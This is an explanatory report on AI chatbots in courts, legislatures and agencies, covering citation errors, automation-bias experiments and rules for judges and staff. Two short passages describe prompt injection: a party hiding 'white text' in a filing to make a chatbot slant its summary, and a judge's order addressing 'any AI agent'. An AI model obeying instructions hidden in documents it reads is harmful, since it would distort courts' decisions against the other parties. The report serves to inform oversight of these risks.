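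Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or had a different name, but a chatbot can also cite a real case that doesn't support its claim. Lexis+ AI, for example, once described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. The link would have worked, so LexisNexis's promise about citations could have been literally true while the answer was wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should ask whether a source justifies the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the source's legal status. A real ruling from another state, for instance, may have no force in the court where it is cited.

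*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. These errors take longer to find than invented cases, because a clerk has to read the ruling and may need to know the field to see what is wrong.

Demir's own experiment suggests one way such errors arise. It uses passages in which an American court cites an earlier case and states in brackets what that case decided. The bracketed words are hidden, and the model has to pick them from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right option with a similar statement about another case and added a sixth option, "none of these". Six generative models still picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did so least often, had scored 88.2% on the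 ordinary version of the test. Most of the models were cheap ones on their lowest reasoning settings, so a stronger model might do better. The result still matters for a judge looking for a precedent that may not exist, because a test that always lists the right answer gives little evidence of how a model would handle that search.

Software can help with the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs and had AI systems with search access look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but more than half of the passages it flagged were not planted errors. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms but found only 62.8% of the errors. Many false alarms involved real cases missing from the free database the systems searched. GPT-5 caught most misdescribed rulings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because the free texts often lack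 page numbers.

### What happens when the chatbot is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something because it wasn't in the output. West Midlands Police made an error of commission when the force cited a football match that Copilot had invented. A judge who overlooks a contrary precedent because it wasn't in the chatbot's answer makes an error of omission, and checking the citations in that answer won't reveal it.

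Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a broader habit they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

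Some participants could consult a chatbot shown beside the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot is fairer. The table includes puzzles on which people could have used the chatbot but didn't.

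| Participants | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average against 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In another experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded.

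Shaw and Nave raised the share of wrong chatbot advice that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3% by paying them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and telling them immediately whether they had got it right. Participants still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it's unclear which of them helped. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

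A 30-second limit lowered accuracy whether or not people had help. It also made them less likely to correct a wrong answer from the chatbot. Lawyers who file invented cases often tell courts they had no time to check, as Liu and colleagues note, and a busy judge is under similar pressure.

### Would officials do better?

These experiments don't show how often a judge or civil servant would accept a wrong answer. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called them "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. The participants had only a chatbot and their own reasoning, while officials know their subject, can open the sources and may have a clerk or an opponent looking for mistakes.

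Officials get less feedback than the paid participants, who learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. A judge may wait a year for an appeal, and most rulings are never appealed, so a judge who accepts a false statement of law will often never find out. Expertise isn't full protection. Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which linked repeated reliance on AI with worse performance when the doctors worked without it.

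People can also trust a machine too little. Shaw and Nave cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though human advisers make mistakes too. Logg and colleagues found instead that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. In the same courthouse, one judge could accept whatever a chatbot writes while another, who was once embarrassed by it, ignores a correct warning.

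The puzzle results show that distrusting a chatbot can lower accuracy. In the first experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time got roughly 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people without one. If they had relied on other chatbots in the same way, one that was right only about 36% of the time would have left them no worse off. For the people with rewards and feedback, the figure was about 53%, because they did better on their own. Current chatbots score above both figures on most legal tests, so relying on one can raise an official's accuracy on average even if the official checks its answers badly.

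### Fewer errors, less checking

A more accurate chatbot may make its readers less careful, because they seldom find anything wrong, but their decisions can still improve. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and an official catches 40% of the errors, so 3% of decisions carry an error. If a better model halves the error rate to 2.5% and the official becomes less careful and catches only 10% of the errors, 2.25% of decisions carry an error.

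If e is the share of answers that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that the official catches, the share of decisions with an error is e × (1 − c). The invented figures below show how much the result depends on the size of the improvement.

| Situation | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Decisions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, careful reader | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| Error rate halved, relaxed reader | 2.5% | 10% | 2.25% |
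| Error rate cut by a quarter, relaxed reader | 3.75% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Relaxed reader, harder questions | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

A decline in checking doesn't prove that decisions have got worse, and critics who report only the decline leave out the change in the error rate. With the error rate halved, even an official who checked nothing would let through fewer errors than before. But a modest improvement in the model can do harm if it leads people to check far less. The last row is the most worrying, because an official who has learned to trust a chatbot on routine questions may also trust it on an unusual one.

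The formula also treats every error as equally bad. A better model's remaining errors may be subtler, such as a slight misdescription of a real case, and so stay in the record longer. If many officials use the same model, they may also repeat the same errors. The formula also leaves out correct answers that a suspicious reader wrongly rejects, which would be a reason to be less suspicious.

### Does a better model deserve more deference?

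The argument for deferring to a chatbot is that if it answers a type of question more accurately than an official, an official who insists on deciding alone will make more mistakes, and other people will suffer for them. A tenant who loses her home because a judge misread a statute is no better off because the judge read it without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. On a narrow question of fact, such as the yearly chance of a flood, accuracy and the effort of checking seem to be the only things that should count.

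The usual reply is that accuracy doesn't supply reasons, accountability or a right to decide. The point about reasons is weaker now that a chatbot can write better reasons than many officials, though those reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. Accountability is harder to replace. An official can sign a chatbot's answer and take the blame, but that accountability is mostly nominal if the official couldn't have spotted the error. The right to decide doesn't depend on accuracy, so a law professor who would decide every case better than the local judge still has no power to decide them.

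In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued over a much broader question, how much authority people should give AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills describes Dario Amodei and others as thinking that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer. Mills also quotes Amodei as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

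Rival executives objected to the idea of a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will to AI. Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". In his view, the Axios report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because their companies were automating the same kinds of work. Axios stood by its report.

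All three men say that people should keep control of society, and Amodei rejects the idea that greater accuracy would entitle AI to govern. They don't say where a task ends and governing begins, which is the practical difficulty for a court. Finding the relevant precedents looks like a task, while deciding whether a man stays in detention is an exercise of government power, even if a chatbot could do it in seconds. Many uses fall in between, such as a summary of the evidence that leaves the judge with only one sensible conclusion.

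The comparison with cars also works less well for rulings than for facts. Engineers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers by counting crashes per mile. Nobody has a similar count of wrong judgments, because for many disputes the only official answer is the one the court gives.

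## What rules bind judges who use chatbots?

Most rules for judges who use chatbots are advice. The US federal courts and the senior judges of England and Wales tell judges to check a chatbot's answers and decide cases themselves, but neither sets a specific penalty or a general duty to tell the parties when they use one. Brazil's rules are binding. The EU will regulate some of the tools that courts use, though not until December 2027.

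### Advice in the United States and England

The US federal courts sent interim guidance to all their judges and staff on 31 July 2025. They declined to share the text, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The fullest public account of the guidance is a letter that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) sent to Senator Grassley that October.

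According to the letter, the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions, which is sensible because no earlier ruling settles them, so the judge has little to check the answer against. Users should independently verify everything AI produces, and they remain accountable for the work, as does anyone who approved the use. The guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. Keeping the guidance private weakens it, because a litigant who suspects a judge of ignoring it can't quote it.

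Individual judges fill the gaps with rules for their own chambers, as Neals and Wingate did after their errors. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, encourages his staff to use AI, but they must clear each new tool with him and check its output on Westlaw or Lexis. He once wrote 130 pages of findings without AI. After releasing them, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public filings. He estimates that with a checked AI draft, the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten. He already knew the case by then, so checking a draft in a new case would probably take longer. But a judge who bans AI outright gives up even a much smaller saving, which would still matter to people waiting for a ruling.

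The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2025) describes a growing body of state court rules but finds no systematic training for judges as of September 2025.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance replaced a version only six months old. It advises judges on which tasks suit AI tools and tells them to check the accuracy of any information from such a tool before relying on it. It also warns that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American and historic material, so an answer that is correct in an American state can be wrong in England. The guidance tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world.

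The English guidance also covers "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. A party could use it to hide an instruction in a filing for any chatbot to present that party's case favourably. A judge would have to read the filing as well as the chatbot's summary to have any chance of noticing that the summary was slanted.

### Brazil's binding rules

Brazil's National Council of Justice issued Resolution 615 in March 2025. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes it in detail. Isabela Ferrari is a federal judge who helped draft the resolution, so she knows it well but isn't a neutral critic.

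Judges in Brazil may use generative AI to summarise documents, transcribe hearings and help with drafting, but they may not ask it what to decide or base a ruling on its output alone. A person must review generated text before it goes into a decision or a draft. Padilla, the Colombian judge, asked ChatGPT whether judges should grant claims like the one before him, which would probably break Brazil's rules. Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process and set out twelve principles for future use.

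The ban on asking a chatbot for a decision is easy to evade. A judge who may not ask whether to release a prisoner can ask for the strongest reasons to refuse, then for a draft that uses them. Judges must also fit the required human review into a heavy workload. Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazilian judges issue an average of about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that allows about 56 minutes per ruling if they spend no time on hearings or interim orders.

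The resolution sorts AI tools into low, medium and high risk, and courts must periodically audit the high-risk ones. Courts can audit systems they build or buy much more easily than a judge's personal ChatGPT account, and Brazilian judges were already using ChatGPT and Claude on their own before the resolution.

| | US federal courts | England and Wales | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Temporary advice | Guidance | Binding |
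| Main limits | Caution against delegating decisions | Legal analysis and unverifiable research not recommended | No asking what to decide; no ruling based only on AI |
| Checking | Users verify all output | Judges check accuracy before relying on it | A person reviews text before it enters a decision |
| Disclosure | Users consider it | No general duty | Transparency requirements vary with risk |
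| Enforcement | Users and approvers are accountable | Judges are personally responsible | Courts audit high-risk systems |

International bodies have added guidelines. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, planned to launch the final version of its guidelines on 4 December 2025, with 15 principles and advice for courts and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. UNESCO intends them as a benchmark for national rules, so they bind judges only in countries that adopt them. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) in the week of UNESCO's planned launch.

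### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI tools more than the judges who use them. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Courts may use such a system, but its maker must meet standards for training data, technical documentation and monitoring after release. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

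The European Commission has published examples of high-risk AI systems to accompany its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the EU's AI Act authoritatively.

| Task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Proofreading a judge's text without changing its content | No |
| Searching case law by keyword or area of law | No |
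| Transcribing a hearing | No |
| Building a timeline of events from the evidence | No |
| Removing names from published decisions | No |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts, and suggesting how they apply | Yes |
| Recommending whether a case is admissible | Yes |
| Drafting the reasoning or the decision, even in a small claim | Yes |

Some of these distinctions are subtle. A tool that searches a transcript for places where a witness mentioned a topic is outside the class, but one that picks out the key arguments may be inside it. Software that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts it doesn't address is exempt, provided the software doesn't suggest how to resolve them. The European Commission is right to treat that last use leniently, because the judge has already formed a view and the software can only give her more to consider.

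A court can't avoid the high-risk class by promising that a judge will review the output. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the draft guidelines human involvement is a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems and doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

The biggest gap concerns ordinary chatbots. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and companies offer ChatGPT and Claude for almost any purpose. A judge who asks one to apply a statute to her case is doing what the high-risk class describes, but the chatbot's maker may never have intended it for courts. The Act covers people who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, but it isn't obvious that typing in a question does so. If it doesn't, the Act will regulate a purpose-built drafting tool more strictly than a general chatbot used for the same job, even though the purpose-built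 tool may well be safer.

The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Some court tools have even longer, because the text adopted by the European Union exempts systems already in use on that date until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

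### Should judges have to tell the parties?

The main argument for disclosure is that parties can't contest a source they don't know about. Lawyers can attack a dictionary definition by citing a better dictionary, but if a judge takes a definition from a chatbot and presents it as her own, the lawyers have to guess where it came from. Disclosure also helps appeal courts. Colombia's Constitutional Court could examine what ChatGPT had contributed to Padilla's ruling because he had printed his questions and its answers. In Neals's case, the public learned about ChatGPT only after a senator asked.

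Disclosure would also make error rates easier to estimate, because researchers could compare how often appeal courts overturn rulings made with and without chatbots. They would need to account for the types of cases involved, since judges might use chatbots mainly for routine ones.

The most serious objection is that judges need privacy to think. They don't publish their clerks' memos or abandoned drafts, so they can test a bad idea and drop it. A judge might ask a chatbot for the best case against her provisional view, and the losing party would want to quote the answer on appeal. The English guidance reflects this tradition. English judges have no general duty to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and the guidance says there is no reason why generative AI could not be a useful secondary tool if they follow its other advice.

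English judges can ask a person without a lawyer whether a chatbot helped write a submission and what checks they did, but that person has no matching right to ask the judge. The difference can be defended because a judge publishes reasons that others can challenge on appeal, while a submission is one side's argument. Those reasons help only if they reveal what the judge relied on, however.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a chatbot is more like a law clerk or an outside expert. A clerk works under the judge's supervision and owes her confidentiality, and nobody expects the judge to disclose each of their conversations. But if the judge privately consulted an engineer about a disputed fact, the parties would rightly want to know what the engineer said. A judge can use a chatbot in both ways in a single session, so one rule for all uses will be wrong for some of them.

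Opponents also worry that if disclosure invites mockery or an appeal, judges may stop using chatbots, or use them secretly on their own phones. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. One Brazilian councillor, for example, hid ChatGPT's role in an ordinance because he thought his colleagues would reject it. But voluntary disclosure does penalise candid judges. Padilla's openness led to a review by his country's constitutional court, which a judge who asked the same questions and kept quiet would probably have escaped. Requiring every judge to disclose would spread the embarrassment more fairly, but would still depend on judges to report themselves.

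Many notices disclosing a judge's use of AI would be useless. "AI tools may have assisted in the preparation of this decision" is true of almost any decision by a judge who uses a modern legal database, and it gives a party nothing to contest. A useful notice would name the product and the date, reproduce the question and the answer, and explain how the judge checked the answer and what she used it for. Writing one takes effort, so it makes sense only where the answer mattered to the decision.

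### Disclosure by grade of reliance

The case for disclosure gets stronger as the chatbot does more of the judge's work. If it only polished her sentences, the parties gain nothing from knowing. If it helped her find a precedent that she then read and cited, how she found it matters little, because the parties can read it too. The chatbot may have missed a contrary ruling, but a clerk might have missed it too, and the losing side has a strong incentive to look for one.

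Facts need more care. A judge who has confirmed a chatbot's figure in an official record can cite the record as her authority. If she can't confirm the figure and it is in dispute, she should put it to the parties before she decides, or leave it out. A notice in the ruling comes too late, because the parties can then respond only by appealing. The same would be true if she had found the figure on a website.

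Full disclosure is most useful in judicial opinions. Newsom published his questions about "physically restrained", so critics could see what the questions left out. A judge who consults a chatbot this way should disclose the attempts she discarded as well as those she quotes.

Disclosure rules work least well for the worst kind of reliance, when a judge lets a chatbot decide the case. Disclosing this would give the parties grounds to appeal, but it wouldn't remedy the fault, and a judge who has done it has the strongest motive to keep quiet.

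A graded rule also relies on judges to classify their own use correctly. To check this, courts could keep a sealed record of judges' exchanges with chatbots, which an appeal court could open for good reason. This would keep deliberation private in ordinary cases and preserve evidence for the rare serious one. It would also let courts count how often judges use chatbots without naming anyone.

The English guidance tells judges to switch off chat history in public chatbots where they can, partly so that the company permanently deletes the conversation after 30 days. This is reasonable advice on confidentiality, but it also removes the record an appeal court would need to see. Judges could follow the advice and still keep a copy of the conversation on the court's own system.

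### A ban on live answers

In November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held a hearing in an employment case at the federal court in East St. Louis, Illinois. Each time she asked a question, the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, typed on his phone before answering. He first said he was writing notes into a "system" that "pulls up my record for me" (Wilkins, 2026, *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*). When Rosenstengel asked whether he was using AI, he readily admitted it. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using AI.

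In an order of 30 November, a federal judge wrote that the lawyer Applewhite was "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). She saw no sign that he had checked whether the answers were accurate or served his client. She imposed no sanction. Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

Rosenstengel then changed her courtroom guidelines to bar lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026). The rule doesn't limit her own use of AI, but it still protects her rulings, because a false answer at a hearing can go straight into a judge's reasoning. Opponents have several days to check the cases in a written brief, but only moments to spot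 an invented one in an oral answer.

The rule is broader than the problem that prompted it. Rosenstengel distinguished Applewhite's conduct from using AI to search the record faster, but the quoted wording seems to forbid both. A literal reading might also ban automatic captions for a litigant who is hard of hearing, though she would presumably allow those. The ban is hardest on people without lawyers, since a chatbot may be their only source of advice, according to the English guidance. They can still use one to prepare beforehand, when they have time to check its answers.

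Her order also contains a footnote with instructions for "any AI agent reading this order". In Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that it isn't clear whether such a note will affect any AI program. If it does, that would be mildly alarming, because the same software might also follow instructions a party had hidden in a filing.

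### Does guidance change what judges do?

At first, the use of AI in justice systems spread faster than guidance on it. UNESCO's draft guidelines (2024) cite a 2023 survey of people working in justice systems, in which 44% already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

Neals and Wingate, the judges in the two best-known American failures, issued their faulty orders shortly before the federal guidance came out, so their cases can't show whether it works. But Neals's intern broke an existing ban, which shows that a rule can fail. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI for some first drafts, told Bloomberg Government that students now arrive having learned to write with these tools and may assume that using them is fine. A rule that nobody explains is unlikely to change that habit. Applewhite's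 case is more discouraging, because he carried on after a judge had told him in person to stop.

The federal guidance also encouraged courts to consider defining which tasks AI may be used for. In a survey of federal judges about five months later, roughly a quarter said their chambers had no official policy on AI. There is no earlier survey to compare, so it is unclear whether that share had fallen.

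Courts adopt policies at different times, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing error rates before and after each policy, using courts that had not yet adopted one as a control. But somebody would have to record the errors, and the Administrative Office told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track even the cases in which judges take action over AI in lawyers' filings.

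## What rules bind legislatures and agencies?

Most rules for legislatures are internal policies. In the US Congress, staff may use chatbots for nearly all their work, and neither chamber is known to have punished anyone for breaking its chatbot rules. EU law has required labels on some AI-generated text since August 2026, but it exempts text that somebody has properly reviewed and takes responsibility for. Most official documents could probably qualify for that exemption.

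### What Congress forbids

The House of Representatives announced a chamber-wide AI policy in September 2024. The policy lets staff propose new tools and sets up a way to evaluate them, according to the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). The fullest account of the current rules is an August 2026 Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that drew on internal policies from the House and Senate.

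Both chambers of the US Congress have approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also approved Claude. House staff may not give a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' details, or use one to create deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. A chatbot may therefore help draft a bill, but a person must finalise it.

That last rule doesn't cover summaries, so the aide who pasted Claude's answer into the summary of Luna's amendment broke no House rule. It also doesn't cover the facts and opinions that lawmakers get from chatbots. One Republican aide said that a subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. The choice of witnesses influences what lawmakers hear long before anyone drafts a bill. Even for bills, it's unclear how carefully the person who finalises the text has to read it. An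 aide who skims a chatbot's amendment and submits it has arguably finalised it personally.

On paper, the penalties range from losing access to AI tools to suspension, dismissal, fines and prison. Nobody the Post asked could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined a staff member. The House's chief administrative officer wouldn't comment on enforcement and the Senate's sergeant at arms didn't respond, so there may have been cases that stayed private. Detection depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, but most of those interviewed didn't know the rules, and a former senior House aide described his office's approach as "a free-for-all".

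### Senator Slotkin's spot checks

Individual offices decide most of the details. Some have adopted AI enthusiastically and others have banned it, according to an interview published by AEI, an American think tank. A House office that wants Copilot is supposed to have a written policy first. Offices without one can adapt *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template that covers prohibited uses and training and includes an acknowledgement agreement. If staff had to sign the agreement, it would be harder for them to claim they didn't know the rules.

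Senator Elissa Slotkin's new AI policy is stricter than the House's. Her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products", such as floor speeches and public remarks. They must take AI training and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. The office also does unannounced spot checks.

Spot checks can work even if they are rare. Suppose an aide has a chatbot write ten documents a year, and the office inspects one document in twenty at random. If the inspector always recognises a violation, the chance of catching the aide within a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Within two years it is 64%. But the inspector will miss some violations, because chatbot prose is hard to distinguish from dull human prose. Checking the chat history would therefore work better than reading the document.

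A Republican press secretary whose office has strict rules on AI complained that other offices had an unfair advantage, since hers could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more relaxed. She had also caught her own assistant breaking the office's policy, and dealt with it in a "very robust conversation". A rule for the whole chamber would remove the disadvantage if enforced.

### Other parliaments

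The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in 2024. It wants AI to support human deliberation and decisions, not replace them. That aim is sensible, but each parliament has to turn it into rules that clerks can easily follow.

Members of both Houses at Westminster and their staff have access to guidance on AI, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members*. w4mp's *Human First, AI Aware*, written for MPs' staff, explains that Parliament encourages cautious use of AI and holds MPs and their staff responsible for what it produces. In February 2026, an MP speaking for the House told colleagues that the guidance is built on having "a human in the loop", according to Westminster Brief. In the same exchange, another MP said Copilot was the only AI they were allowed to use.

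The House of Commons also has its own officials, who serve all MPs. Some help backbenchers draft bills and amendments and have access to Copilot's chat tool, according to Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026). The House keeps no records of how officials use that tool, according to a November 2025 answer in Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons*. If a backbencher's bill contained an odd clause, it would be hard to establish whether a chatbot had suggested it.

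The Australian parliament warns people who use public chatbots to enter only public information and to check the results carefully. Its departments share a central register of AI uses, according to the Department of the Senate's *AI transparency statement*. They must also meet the requirements of the Digital Transformation Agency, which is responsible for AI policy across the Australian government.

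| | Tools | Human review | Records or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | AI may not finalise legislation | Mostly left to staff to report |
| Slotkin's office | Not reported | AI may not generate final products | Unannounced spot checks |
| House of Commons | Copilot | A "human in the loop" | No records of officials' use |
| Australian parliament | Public chatbots, for public data only | Check results before use | Central register of uses |

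None of these bodies is known to keep the questions that staff ask chatbots. Australia's register of AI uses comes closest. It could show, for example, that a department summarises documents with AI, but not which summary was wrong or what the user had asked for.

The rules also don't seem to have produced much voluntary disclosure. In their study of parliamentary texts, Suvanto and colleagues found AI-assisted passages in 243 of about 4,200 Westminster documents, and none of the 243 mentioned the use of AI, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency*. The documents were ministers' statements, which civil servants usually draft, so guidance for MPs may not have applied to the people who wrote them.

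### Evidence from outside

Rules for staff don't bind the people who send evidence to a parliament. After the Australian parliament published a submission containing Bard's false accusations against accounting firms, officials hoped to find a fact-checking tool, according to iTnews. Such a tool might catch an invented scandal at a large company, but it would be less likely to catch a slightly wrong figure from an obscure report.

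South Oxfordshire District Council in England asks anyone who has used AI in a submission to declare it, review all the content and accept full responsibility for its accuracy. The council may ask for supporting evidence if something looks wrong. It judges a submission on its information and evidence whether or not the sender used AI, so honest people have little reason to hide that they used it.

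A declaration alone wouldn't have prevented the Australian mistake, since the academics had declared their use of Bard. A committee clerk who knows that a chatbot helped with a long document still doesn't know which claims to check.

### The EU's duty to label text

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations, including public authorities, to disclose when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* confirms that a later deadline, 2 December 2026, applied only to a separate duty requiring makers of existing AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output.

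The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly. The term includes politics, public administration, justice, policing, health and consumer safety, so nearly anything an agency publishes would count. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question.

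Text is exempt from labelling if it meets two conditions. A person must have reviewed it, or an editor must have controlled its content, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission defines review quite strictly:

- The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance of the text.
- Checking the facts is the minimum. Correcting the spelling, approving the text after a glance or having another AI system review it isn't enough.
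- If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exemption is lost.

The last condition would apply to the planning officer whose chatbot changed "in most winters" to "in some winters" while shortening her paragraph, if she had published the new version without rereading it.

Most official documents could meet both conditions easily, because agencies already have someone approve what they publish and are legally responsible for it. The Commission's examples of exempt text include an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approved before it went out. The example mentions approval but not fact-checking, and busy officials may well remember it better than the definition. Police can also publish some unreviewed warnings without a label, such as one about a terrorist threat, if the law authorises that use of AI.

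The exception is reasonable in principle. If an expert has checked every sentence, readers lose little by not knowing who wrote the first draft, and a label on every document would soon mean nothing. But outsiders can't see the review. An agency should publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, though it doesn't have to publish what the reviewer checked. A missing label could mean that nobody used AI, that somebody reviewed the AI text well, or that somebody reviewed it badly and the agency thinks the text is exempt.

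Signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) may help a little. Signatories promise to have suitable policies for human review before publication, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

The duty also covers only published text. The Commission excludes private correspondence, internal documents and anything restricted to a small closed group. If the EU rules had applied in Britain and the United States, they would probably not have covered the letters cancelling humanities grants, the immigration agent's use-of-force report or the West Midlands Police report, which went to an advisory group. They might have required a label on the summary of Luna's amendment, where the stray words "Claude responded:" accidentally revealed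 the use of AI.

### Reports that governments buy

The labelling duty may also not cover consultants' reports. The Commission excludes a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with regulations, because the advice isn't published to inform the public. It also says a company isn't responsible for labelling an advertisement it commissions if it doesn't control whether or how the advertising agency uses AI. A ministry that bought and published a report a consultant wrote with a chatbot could similarly argue that it never used AI itself. That argument might fail, since the ministry chose to publish the text, but the Commission's guidelines don't settle the question.

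A ministry can put its own terms in a consultant's contract without waiting for a court. It could require the consultant to say where a chatbot supplied facts or opinions, keep the questions and answers until the ministry has accepted the report, and correct any invented sources free of charge. The ministry would still have to look up some of the references, because a consultant can't disclose an invented source they haven't noticed.

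### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure for a policy paper would cover each claim separately. In this invented example, a council officer is writing a paper on whether to refuse new houses on a lane that floods. She has asked a chatbot which other councils refuse such houses, how often the lane has flooded and whether raised floors would make the houses safe. Her disclosure starts with the product and model name, the date and the exact wording of her questions. A table then lists every claim that first came from the chatbot.

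| Claim in the paper | Chatbot's answer | How she checked it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two councils refuse such houses | Four councils do | Opened all four councils' planning policies; two said so | Planning officer |
| The lane closed in 9 of the past 20 winters | 4 of 20 | Council's log of road closures | Highways clerk |
| Raised floors are not enough, because an ambulance could not reach the houses | Raised floors are enough | Worked through the flood depths and the route | Drainage engineer |

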